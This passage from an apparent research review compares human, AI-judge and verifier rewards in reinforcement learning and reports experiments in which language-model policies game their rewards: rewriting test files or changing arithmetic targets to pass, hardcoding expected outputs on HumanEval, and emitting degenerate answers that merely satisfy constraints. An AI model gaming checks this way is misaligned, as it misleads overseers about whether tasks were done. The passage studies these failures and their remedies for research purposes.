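Zhang measured that directly for ordinary tests, in the two-arm experiment on 250 exercises from MBPP, a set of short Python problems. The strengthened arm replaced the original three or so tests per exercise with about 105 automatically generated ones from a companion project, MBPP+. Both arms trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct for 400 GRPO steps with no KL penalty. Zhang preregistered the main comparison, meaning the analysis was fixed in writing before the results were collected. A loss of up to 1.5 percentage points would still count as harmless.

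Zhang compared the trained policies by having them write eight programs for each of 292 new exercises and running extra tests like those used to reward the strengthened arm. That arm ended 0.20 points ahead, with a 95% upper bound of 0.75 points, well inside the margin. Both arms had improved on the starting model by 2.3 to 2.9 points on new MBPP exercises, so the gap was not small because neither had learned anything. Scoring with the same kind of test should have favoured the strengthened arm, if anything. Even so, five seeds cannot reliably detect a true gap between 0.2 and 1.5 points.

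During training, about 58.8% of the programs in the original-tests arm earned a reward, compared with 50.4% in the strengthened arm, an inflation of 8.37 points. But only 50.0% of the programs in the original-tests arm also passed the extra tests. Zhang counts the remaining 8.8% as false positives, which made up about 15% of that arm's rewarded programs. A developer who compared only the training rewards would have chosen the wrong arm.

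### What the weak tests rewarded

The extra tests contain errors too, so a correct program can fail them. In one exercise, the program must return the length of the longest run of capital letters in a text. The reference solution that produced the expected outputs has a bug, so the expected output for "Aaa" is 0 instead of 1, and a correct program fails 48 of the 102 extra tests. Another exercise includes a test on an empty text, but its instructions don't define the answer for that case.

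Zhang therefore classified all 2,821 false positives under written rules and found that 47.57% were genuinely wrong programs. The 95% interval is wide, from 36.4% to 60.5%, because the cases cluster in a few exercises. The estimate started at 68.84% and fell as Zhang found more faulty tests and time limits that were too strict. By the final count, about 4 in every 100 programs from the original-tests arm were both wrong and rewarded. The extra tests also missed some errors, since 1.25% of the programs they rewarded in the main runs failed the original tests.

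Before training, Zhang ran a check that took little compute and predicted where false positives would occur. The untrained model wrote 16 programs per exercise, and Zhang measured what share of the programs that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. Across exercises, this share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the false-positive share during training. On the 77 exercises that the check flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the other 173. According to Zhang, repairing the tests for 18 exercises would remove about half of the false positives, although some of those repairs would be to the extra tests.

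False positives, which passed the weak tests but failed the extra ones, made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, with no clear trend. The policy did have opportunities to learn to exploit the weak tests. In 11.9% of the GRPO groups with at least one rewarded program, every rewarded program was a false positive, so the update favoured only false positives.

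Zhang attributes this to selection, since the untrained model already made the same kinds of error. Zhang checked this by looking for 11 errors that recurred during training in new programs from the untrained models that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. Nine of the 11 were at least as common in those programs as during training. The policy also did not settle on a single trick. In the exercise with the most persistent problem, all 55 wrong programs were different.

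Zhang repeated the experiment with two other small models.

| | Qwen2.5-Coder, 1.5 billion | DeepSeek-Coder, 1.3 billion | Llama 3.2, 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the check and later false positives | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Rise in false-positive share on flagged exercises, compared with the rest | 43.8 points | 45.6 points | 34.4 points |
| False positives that were genuinely wrong | 47.6% | 45.4% | 62.8% |
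| Lead of the strengthened arm on flagged new exercises | +1.60 points | −1.39 points | Positive, but uncertain |

The first three rows agree well, although Zhang audited Llama's false positives less thoroughly, so its 62.8% is less reliable. Only the last row suggests that weak tests harmed what the policy learned. That evidence is weak because Zhang ran the analysis after seeing the data, five exercises accounted for 60% of the effect in the Qwen model, and the DeepSeek model showed the opposite effect.

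To test whether gaming appears with longer training, Zhang trained the DeepSeek and Llama models again for 800 steps, with three seeds per arm. The share of groups in which only false positives were rewarded did not grow. This is fairly strong evidence for the DeepSeek model, but the Llama runs varied so much that they would have missed a rise of about four points more often than not. All these models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and worked on short exercises, and the longer runs used the same 250 exercises. The results do not show what a more capable policy would do with weak tests on long programs, where it would have more ways to pass the tests without solving the task.

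### A test file that the policy can edit

Policies that work as coding agents can often edit files, including the tests. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studies this with a small task in which the policy must combine several numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. For example, given 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 22, it could write 3 × 5 + 7. One file holds the numbers, the target and a space for the answer, and another holds the test. The policy can edit both.

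The proxy reward is 1 if the test passes. The gold reward, which the researchers never used in the main training runs, is 1 only if the answer solves the original problem. A policy can earn the proxy reward without solving the problem by rewriting the test so that it always passes, or by changing the target to a number it can reach. A response that earns the proxy reward but not the gold reward counts as cheating. A program can check the arithmetic exactly, so these cases need no audit, unlike Zhang's false positives.

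Khalifa and colleagues first trained eight chat models directly with GRPO. Only two learned to cheat, and the other six got better at the arithmetic. The researchers then trained the models that had not cheated to imitate a stronger model's solutions, a common preparatory step. They collected 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, which sometimes cheated when it could not find an answer. Following usual practice, they kept every solution that passed the test. Of the 15,599 that remained, about 1.2%, or fewer than 200, were cheats.

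After this preparation, the same reinforcement learning had very different results. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost never cheated at first, but it started to exploit the test within 100 steps and by the end cheated on 96.3% of problems with greedy decoding. Qwen3-8B also reached a very high rate, but two smaller models stayed below 20%, and Llama 3.1 8B hardly cheated at all.

The best evidence that the cheating examples were responsible comes from a matched run with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The researchers removed the cheats from the imitation data and repeated the reinforcement learning with the same test as the reward. Cheating stayed near zero, and by the end the policy solved about 78% of the problems honestly. Since the reward was the same in both runs, the difference came from what the policy had learned before reinforcement learning.

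The researchers also varied the share of cheats while keeping the imitation data at 2,000 examples. Llama 3.2 3B, one of the models that had stayed below 20%, reached a cheating rate of about 80% whether the share was 5%, 10% or 20%, though it got there more slowly with fewer cheats. Qwen2.5-3B reached about 19% with a 5% share and roughly 45–52% with higher shares. The share of cheats needed to produce frequent cheating therefore varies by model, and a result from one model is weak evidence about another.

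The imitation data may also have influenced how the policies cheated. The prepared 7-billion-parameter model nearly always rewrote the test, whereas Qwen2.5-3B, which had learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone, always changed the target. The two models also differ in size, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the preparation.

### Why one kind of false positive spread

Zhang trained small Qwen models with GRPO and rewarded them for passing tests, as did Khalifa and colleagues. False positives stayed level in Zhang's experiment but became dominant in Khalifa's, probably because the cheat in Khalifa's experiment worked more widely. Rewriting the test succeeds on every problem, so rewarding it once makes the policy more likely to do it everywhere. Zhang's wrong programs contained many different errors, each accepted by the tests of a particular exercise, so rewarding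 one did little to help the policy pass the next exercise. Zhang's models also had no cheating examples to imitate and could not edit the tests. Neither paper varied all these factors, so their separate effects remain unknown.

Cheating learned on the arithmetic task carried over to ordinary programming problems. Khalifa and colleagues tested three models on HumanEval, a set of Python exercises, and showed them up to three of the tests. A small OpenAI model judged whether the programs that passed had cheated, for example by copying the expected outputs into the code. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the cheating rate rose from 3% before any training to 38% after reinforcement learning. The model cheated differently than it had on the arithmetic task, which suggests that it had learned something broader than how to rewrite a particular file. The judge's agreement with human labels was moderate to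 substantial, so the exact rates are uncertain.

Some remedies stopped the cheating but damaged the policy. A strict instruction not to change the tests reduced the share of problems solved honestly to zero, and a milder one left it near 40%. Lowering the reward whenever the policy had tampered with a file kept cheating below 20% and let honest performance keep improving. In this task, comparing the files before and after detects every cheat, because cheating always requires an edit. The comparison would not detect an incorrect program that passes because the tests are weak, since that requires no edit.

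*Right in the Right Way* (2026) uses the same task to compare rewards, starting every run from the same checkpoint, a version of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct trained to imitate solutions, 10% of which were cheats. One method combined the test result with a second reward for responses that a learned model could not distinguish from the imitated solutions. Because most of those solutions were honest, a policy that cheats on most problems should lose some of the second reward. The combination nearly matched the accuracy of a policy trained on the gold reward, with very little cheating. Training on the second reward alone also produced little cheating but hardly improved accuracy. The method depends on mostly honest examples, and the researchers caution that it will not always prevent gaming.

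## Confounds that change what a comparison shows

Two arms that start from the same policy and differ only in reward source can still diverge in other ways. One reward may change the policy faster, lengthen its answers, or pass through a reward model that adds its own errors. The gap between the arms then includes these side effects as well as the effect of the source, and few experiments control for all of them.

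### Unequal training pressure

Researchers often compare arms after the same number of training steps, but a step against one reward can move the policy much further than a step against another. Suppose two arms reach these gold scores (all invented) at two distances from the starting policy:

| | KL divergence 5 | KL divergence 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Arm A | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Arm B | 0.55 | 0.58 |

A comparison at equal steps can favour either arm, depending on how fast each one diverges and when the researchers stop training. Arm A scores 0.60 at a divergence of 5 and 0.50 at 20, while arm B scores 0.55 and 0.58. If both diverge at the same speed, A leads when they reach 5 and B leads when they reach 20. If A has reached 20 after 300 steps and B has only reached 5, B leads by 0.55 to 0.50. If B has reached 20 and A has only reached 5, A leads by 0.60 to 0.58.

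In real runs, too, the choice of checkpoint can decide which arm looks better. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained several models to write Python programs, with and without random errors in the test results. The best score of Llama 3.1 8B on new problems was 0.658 with clean rewards and 0.651 with 10% errors. By the last checkpoint, the clean arm had fallen to 0.505 and the noisy arm to 0.542. The noisy arm was a single run, so the reversal may be chance.

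How training restrains a policy matters as much as when it stops. Ackermann and colleagues trained the same Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K with either a rule that checked the final answer or an AI judge that saw the correct answer. They used no restraint, a KL penalty, or gradient regularization, which steers training away from sharp reward peaks, where a small change in the policy changes its score a lot. The table shows the test accuracy of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which started at 37.5%.

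| Restraint | Rule | AI judge | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.9% | 1.9% | 71.0 points |
| KL penalty | 72.4% | 55.5% | 16.9 points |
| Gradient regularization | 75.7% | 67.8% | 7.9 points |

The judge did worse than the rule in every setting, and the same was true of a smaller model trained with three seeds. But a researcher who tried only one setting could have reported a gap of either 71 points or 8.

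To control for this, researchers can plot each arm's gold score against its KL divergence, put equal effort into tuning each arm's learning rate and penalty, and decide how to choose checkpoints before seeing the results. Gao and colleagues found that the divergences are comparable only if the arms use the same optimizer.

### Reward scale

Giving two arms the same KL penalty does not restrain them equally if their rewards have different ranges. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, start from a known formula for the policy that balances reward r against a KL penalty of weight β:

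π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β)

Here π₀(y) is the starting policy's probability of response y. The odds of one response against another therefore grow by a factor of e^(Δr/β), where Δr is the difference in their rewards. If β were 0.5, for example, a verifier that gives 1 to a right answer and 0 to a wrong one would multiply the odds of the right answer by e², or about 7. A judge that gives them 5 and 1 would multiply the odds by e⁸, or about 3,000.

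The judge used by Ackermann and colleagues scored answers from 1 to 5, and their version of GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation. The same penalty weight could therefore have been stronger relative to the reward in one of their two arms than in the other.

Standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which removes the difference in scale but can give a judge's faint preference as much weight as a verifier's clear pass. Suppose a judge gives seven of eight answers 0.80 and the other 0.81. The favoured answer gets a weight of +2.65 and each of the others −0.38, the same weights that would result if a verifier accepted one answer and rejected seven. Researchers can avoid both problems by converting every source's scores to 0 or 1. This discards any useful detail in the judge's scores, so an additional arm with the original scores would show how much that detail helps.

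### Response length

A reward can favour long answers, and evaluators may then prefer the trained policy's answers for their length. In the Google experiment's summarization task, correcting for length lowered both policies' win rates against the baseline by about 12 points.

A length limit can also distort results, because an answer that runs past it fails however good its reasoning was. A policy can therefore raise its score just by learning to finish in time. Plesner and colleagues found that early responses in their runs often ran out of tokens. A response without a properly marked code block received −0.25, and the researchers kept this penalty when they corrupted the test results. In the clean arm, Qwen3 8B's score rose from 0.487 to 0.884, but we can't tell from their records how much of the rise came from better programs and how much from finishing and formatting the answer.

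All arms should have the same token limit, and researchers should report the average length and the share of cut-off answers for each. If one arm scores higher but produces much longer answers, comparing gold scores at matched lengths shows how much of its lead remains. Any length penalty has to apply to every arm, or it becomes another difference between them.

### Label volume and quality

Human labels cost more than AI labels, so a human-label arm often has fewer of them. At the prices Lee and colleagues estimated, $6,700 buys 10,000 human labels or about 112,000 AI labels. An experiment can compare the quality of the labels by giving both arms the same number, or compare what a developer could buy by giving both arms the same budget. If the square-root rule that Aouad and colleagues proposed holds, the extra AI labels would add little to the largest possible gain, so a modest difference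 in quality could outweigh them.

Christiano and colleagues controlled for label volume by training on several numbers of synthetic comparisons, so they could estimate how many synthetic comparisons were equivalent to a set of human ones. With a single label count per arm, they would have learned only which arm did better.

Lee and colleagues kept only the summary pairs on which the human labeler was confident. This filtering probably made the human labels better than those a developer would normally get.

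A verifier can score every response the policy writes, so comparing it with 10,000 human labels changes the amount of feedback as well as its source. Researchers could separate the two effects by having the verifier label the same 10,000 responses and training a reward model on its verdicts.

### The reward model between labeler and policy

Human judgments usually reach the policy through a learned reward model, while a judge or verifier can score responses directly. Lee and colleagues got better results when an AI labeler scored summaries directly, but adding a reward model helped in the CodeScaler experiment. Researchers therefore have to measure the reward model's effect in each case.

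Reward models trained by the same recipe also differ from one another. Ackermann and colleagues repeated their whole process three times for a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, from fine-tuning and sampling responses to training the reward model and the policy. Gradient regularization did clearly better than the alternatives when the reward model was weak. With the most accurate of the three reward models, a KL penalty whose reference point is periodically reset to the current policy did best. An experiment with only one reward model would have produced only one of these rankings.

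The cleanest control is to train the same kind of reward model on each source's labels, with several seeds. Extra arms in which the judge and the verifier score responses directly would show how much the reward model changes the result.

### Evaluators who share a bias with the reward

In another experiment, on general instructions, Ackermann and colleagues used GPT-4.1 Nano both to choose the preferred responses for training the reward models and to judge the finished policies. The win rate of a 3-billion-parameter policy rose from 26.3% to 59.2% with gradient regularization. Any preference of GPT-4.1 Nano's that people would not share counts as quality in both training and evaluation. This does little to bias their comparison, because every arm learned from the same labels, but it would favour the AI arm in a comparison of human and AI labels.

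A policy trained on a verifier's reward can have the same advantage. On GSM8K, one rule both supplied one arm's reward and measured the accuracy of both arms. If the rule rejected correct answers because of their format, only the policy trained on it had an incentive to learn the accepted format.

One safeguard is to have every reward source grade every arm. If each source gives its highest score to the policy trained on it, the experiment has mostly measured differences between the sources. A measure that no arm trained on, such as expert review of a random sample, can help show which policy is better.

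The result of a comparison can depend on the metric as well as the grader. In Plesner and colleagues' experiment, the policy trained with 40% noise wrote a correct program on 75.6% of single attempts, compared with 81.4% with clean training. When each policy had 16 attempts and needed only one correct program, the two did equally well.

### Tasks that suit only one source

A program can check only part of some tasks. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) studied requests with added constraints, such as a required number of words or digits. A program checks whether a response meets the constraints but not whether it answers the request. AI judges rated DeepSeek V4 Pro's answer to one request 9.33 out of 10. When the request also required exactly five numbers, the model replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which met the constraint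 but scored 2.00.

The researchers then trained five model configurations of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters with GRPO, rewarding only constraint satisfaction. In another arm, they added a bonus based on the probability the starting policy gave the response when shown only the request, without the constraint. The policy received this bonus only when that probability fell within a range set by the starting policy's answers with and without the constraint. Without an upper limit on the probability, the policy learned to repeat predictable phrases.

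| Average over five configurations | Constraint score (0–100) | Quality of the answer (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.98 | 4.51 |
| Constraint reward only | 44.93 | 2.96 |
| Constraint reward with bonus | 34.64 | 4.59 |

If an experiment compared this verifier with an AI judge, the winner would depend on the gold measure. Constraint scores would favour the verifier, and overall quality would probably favour the judge. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, rated the quality, so those scores also reflect an AI judge's preferences. Still, Yoon and colleagues found the same weakness on three other instruction-following tests, which used rubrics. The models trained only on constraints beat their starting versions in 14 of 45 comparisons, against 40 of 45 for those trained with the bonus.

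A fair comparison needs a task that every reward source can assess in full, or at least a separate gold measure for each part of the task.

### Random and persistent errors

Two rewards with equal error rates can still differ, so matching error rates, as researchers sometimes do, does not make two sources comparable. Suppose two verifiers accept every right answer and 20% of wrong ones. The first makes its mistakes at random, so any wrong answer earns 0.2 on average, while the right answer earns 1. The second always accepts the same fifth of wrong answers, so each of those earns 1, as much as the right answer. If one of those wrong answers is easier to write than the right one, the policy can raise its reward by writing it everywhere.

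Plesner and colleagues tested random errors by reversing some test results on programming problems, each of which had three tests. They chose which results to reverse anew each time a problem came up, and in the main runs they reversed the results for all responses to a prompt together. Qwen3 8B ended within one point of the 0.890 it scored without added errors at error rates of up to 20%, and within about two points at 30%. These differences are smaller than the uncertainty, since the interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. At 40%, the model did much worse.

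Training worked despite so many errors because of how GRPO weights answers. Reversing every verdict for a prompt gives each answer exactly the opposite weight. If this happens 20% of the time, the average weight is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 times the correct one. It is smaller but keeps the correct sign, as it does at any error rate below 50%.

Random errors that occur at the same rate can have different effects. The table gives the best scores for Qwen3 8B when 10% of results were reversed.

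| What was reversed together | Best score |
|---|---|
| Nothing (clean rewards) | 0.900 |
| All results for all responses to a prompt | 0.891 |
| One test's results for all responses to a prompt | 0.893 |
| All results for one response | 0.864 |
| One result at a time | 0.854 |

Errors that affect single responses change how those responses rank within their group, and the policy learns from that ranking. The last three rows rest on two runs each, so the gaps are uncertain, but a different model, GLM4, also did better when errors affected the whole group.

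Persistent errors are more dangerous, as the planted "python" flaw showed. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* shows more broadly that systematic errors can delay learning, stop it early or make it collapse, depending on their pattern. Neither the overall error rate nor the gap between how often the verifier accepts right and wrong answers reliably predicts which will happen. The researchers planted these errors by hand in a simple task, whereas a real verifier may have several flaws that interact.

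Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with AI judges that predicted whether each test would pass. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the policy's score peaked at 0.704 and fell to 0.652 while the judge's reward kept rising. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.871 and barely fell. These were single runs, and the judges differed in the number and pattern of their errors, so either could explain the different results.

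### The same wrong answer on many prompts

Even persistent errors differ in how harmful they are. Li and colleagues trained a tiny language model, with about 100,000 parameters, on 64 single-digit multiplication problems, using a verifier that accepted the right answer and one wrong answer per problem. This kept the false-positive rate constant while they varied only how many problems shared the same accepted wrong answer.

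Before training, an average of 12.8% of the answers the verifier accepted on each problem were wrong. When the verifier accepted each wrong answer on only one problem, training cut this share to 2.5%, and the policy's accuracy reached 97.4%. When it accepted the same wrong answer on all 64 problems, the share ended at 16.0% and accuracy at 84.0%, though the final share varied from 2% to 56% across these ten runs. The difference between the two conditions was much larger with ordinary GRPO and eight sampled responses per problem, where the share rose by about 66 points when one wrong answer worked on every problem and fell by about 10 points when each worked on only one.

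All problems share the model's parameters, so an update on one problem changes the answers to others. Suppose the policy earns a reward on a share V of its attempts, and GRPO subtracts this average without dividing by the standard deviation. A wrong answer gets a weight of 1 − V where the verifier accepts it and −V where it rejects it. If the policy writes the answer equally often on every problem, and the verifier accepts it on a share u of them, the total push is

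u(1 − V) − (1 − u)V = u − V

With V at 0.45, a wrong answer accepted on 70% of problems gets a push of +0.25, and one accepted on 20% gets −0.25. If the policy's pass rate later rises to 0.80, the push on the first answer becomes −0.10. The formula gives only a rough direction, because other effects in the experiment were about as large. In the main runs, the policy wrote each wrong answer mostly on problems where it was accepted, which weakened the push from the other problems.

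Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the model to check that sharing one model was responsible. The number of problems that accepted the same wrong answer then made almost no difference.

They also compared two repairs to a verifier that accepted one widely shared wrong answer and one problem-specific wrong answer on each problem. Both repairs removed the same number of errors, but removing the shared answer led to 98.7% accuracy, while removing the specific ones led to 90.9%. At a higher learning rate, the difference grew to 38 points.

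Li and colleagues used a tiny model and taught it the wrong answers before reinforcement learning. The direction of the effect also depended on the learning rate, and some settings amplified even wrong answers that worked on only one problem. They suggest that their mechanism may explain why false positives stayed level in Zhang's programming experiment but spread when Khalifa and colleagues let the policy rewrite the test. They have not tested this on either model. A comparison of reward sources could check it by measuring on how many prompts the same kind of wrong answer is accepted, and how often the starting policy writes it on those prompts.

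### The starting policy

Starting every arm from one checkpoint removes a difference between the arms, but the result may hold only for that checkpoint. Moya and colleagues showed this in a simplified setting where each prompt has a fixed list of possible responses and the researchers can calculate every probability exactly. The verifier accepted two-thirds of the starting policy's responses in all cases, and only the share of wrong ones among them varied:

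- With 10% wrong, the verifier's reward and correctness both rose.
- With 30% wrong, correctness rose at first and then fell while the reward kept rising.
- With 50% wrong, correctness fell throughout.

The update reinforces accepted responses in proportion to how often the policy writes them, so the more accepted errors a policy already makes, the more strongly the update pushes it to make more.

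Moya and colleagues then tested a language model with 500 million parameters. It had to replace six digits with pairs of digits according to a rule, but the verifier checked only the final pair. Each prompt contained a hint with the correct final pair and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint earned full reward. They first trained the model on a mix of correct solutions, copied hints and rejected answers. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, up from 69.5%, but the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. The pattern was the same in all five seeds.

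A second mixture of demonstrations led to a similar collapse. Moya and colleagues caution that changing the mixture also changes how the model responds to updates, so the language-model runs do not isolate the effect of the starting share of errors. Khalifa and colleagues provide better evidence of such an effect in a language model. In their arithmetic task, removing the few cheats from the imitation data kept later cheating near zero.

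Researchers comparing reward sources should therefore repeat the experiment from at least two checkpoints and measure each source's false positives on the starting policy's answers. Checking correctness during training need not take many labels. Moya and colleagues checked about a quarter of the accepted answers, 72 per run, and used the results to steer the updates away from errors, and correctness rose to 95.2%. Researchers running a comparison would use such checks only for measurement, because correcting one arm's updates would give that arm an extra source of reward.

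### Gains from uninformative rewards

A policy may improve during training even if its reward is only weakly related to correctness. Plesner and colleagues cite *Spurious Rewards* by Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), which found that Qwen models can learn mathematics from incorrect reward signals. They also cite a rebuttal by Zhu and Kang, *Noisy Data Is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which found that noise hurts performance. If the earlier result holds for a given model, a rise in its accuracy does not show that the reward source was good.

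Several other parts of training could produce such a gain. Wang found that training made sampled answers more accurate by sharpening the policy's existing preferences, with little change in its greedy answers. In the programming runs by Plesner and colleagues, the policy could still learn from the penalty for a missing code block when the test results carried no information.

Their small trial on science questions shows why a control is useful. Qwen3 8B scored 54.0% before training, 60.0% after training with clean rewards, and 60.3% after training in which all verdicts for a prompt were reversed 30% of the time. These are the best scores of single runs, and the noisy reward was still informative. Without an arm trained on purely random rewards, we can't tell how much of the six-point gain required a reward at all. That arm should keep any formatting rewards the other arms have, so that the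 remaining difference comes from the judgment of correctness.

### An experiment with all three sources

No one appears to have published an experiment that trains one policy on one task with human labels, an AI judge and a verifier. Ackermann and colleagues come closest, comparing a rule with an AI judge on GSM8K, but they trained their learned reward models on other tasks, using labels from other models instead of people.

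Short programming exercises would suit such an experiment, because people can read and run a program, a judge can read it, and a verifier can run tests. Each source would answer the same question about a program, whether it does what the exercise asks, with a yes or a no. This puts all the rewards on one scale. It also avoids pairwise choices, which a verifier cannot make when both programs pass. The experiment would need six arms:

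| Who judges the programs | How the judgment reaches the policy |
|---|---|
| People | Reward model |
| AI judge | Reward model |
| Verifier | Reward model |
| AI judge | Directly |
| Verifier | Directly |
| No one (random verdicts) | Directly |

The three reward models would have the same design and learn from the same programs, so differences between their arms would come from the labels. Comparing a direct arm with the matching reward-model arm would show what the reward model changes. The verifier would use the few tests that come with each exercise. The gold measure would be a much larger hidden set of tests. Experts would check the programs it rejects, since Zhang found that fewer than half of the apparent false positives were actually wrong. They would also read a random sample of accepted programs from every arm.

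The researchers would run several seeds from at least two starting checkpoints, plot gold scores against KL divergence, and decide in advance how to choose checkpoints. At the end, people, the AI judge and the verifier would all grade the programs from every arm. If the judge accepted the judge-trained policy's wrong programs far more often than people did, the policy would have learned to exploit something specific to the judge.

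No arm in the table has people score the policy's programs directly, because that would take too much labor. The evaluators hired by Wen and colleagues spent about nine minutes on each program. At that rate, labeling 5,000 programs once to train a reward model would take about 750 hours. Scoring every program directly in a run of 400 steps with 32 programs per step would take 12,800 judgments, or about 9,600 hours across five seeds. A shorter run with live human scores could at least test whether the reward model hides or adds errors in the human arm.

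Programming leaves little room for flattery or persuasive writing, so studying them would require a second task. Reading questions with an answer key would work if the policy had to argue for its answer, as in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, and if the policy, judge and human labelers all had the full text.
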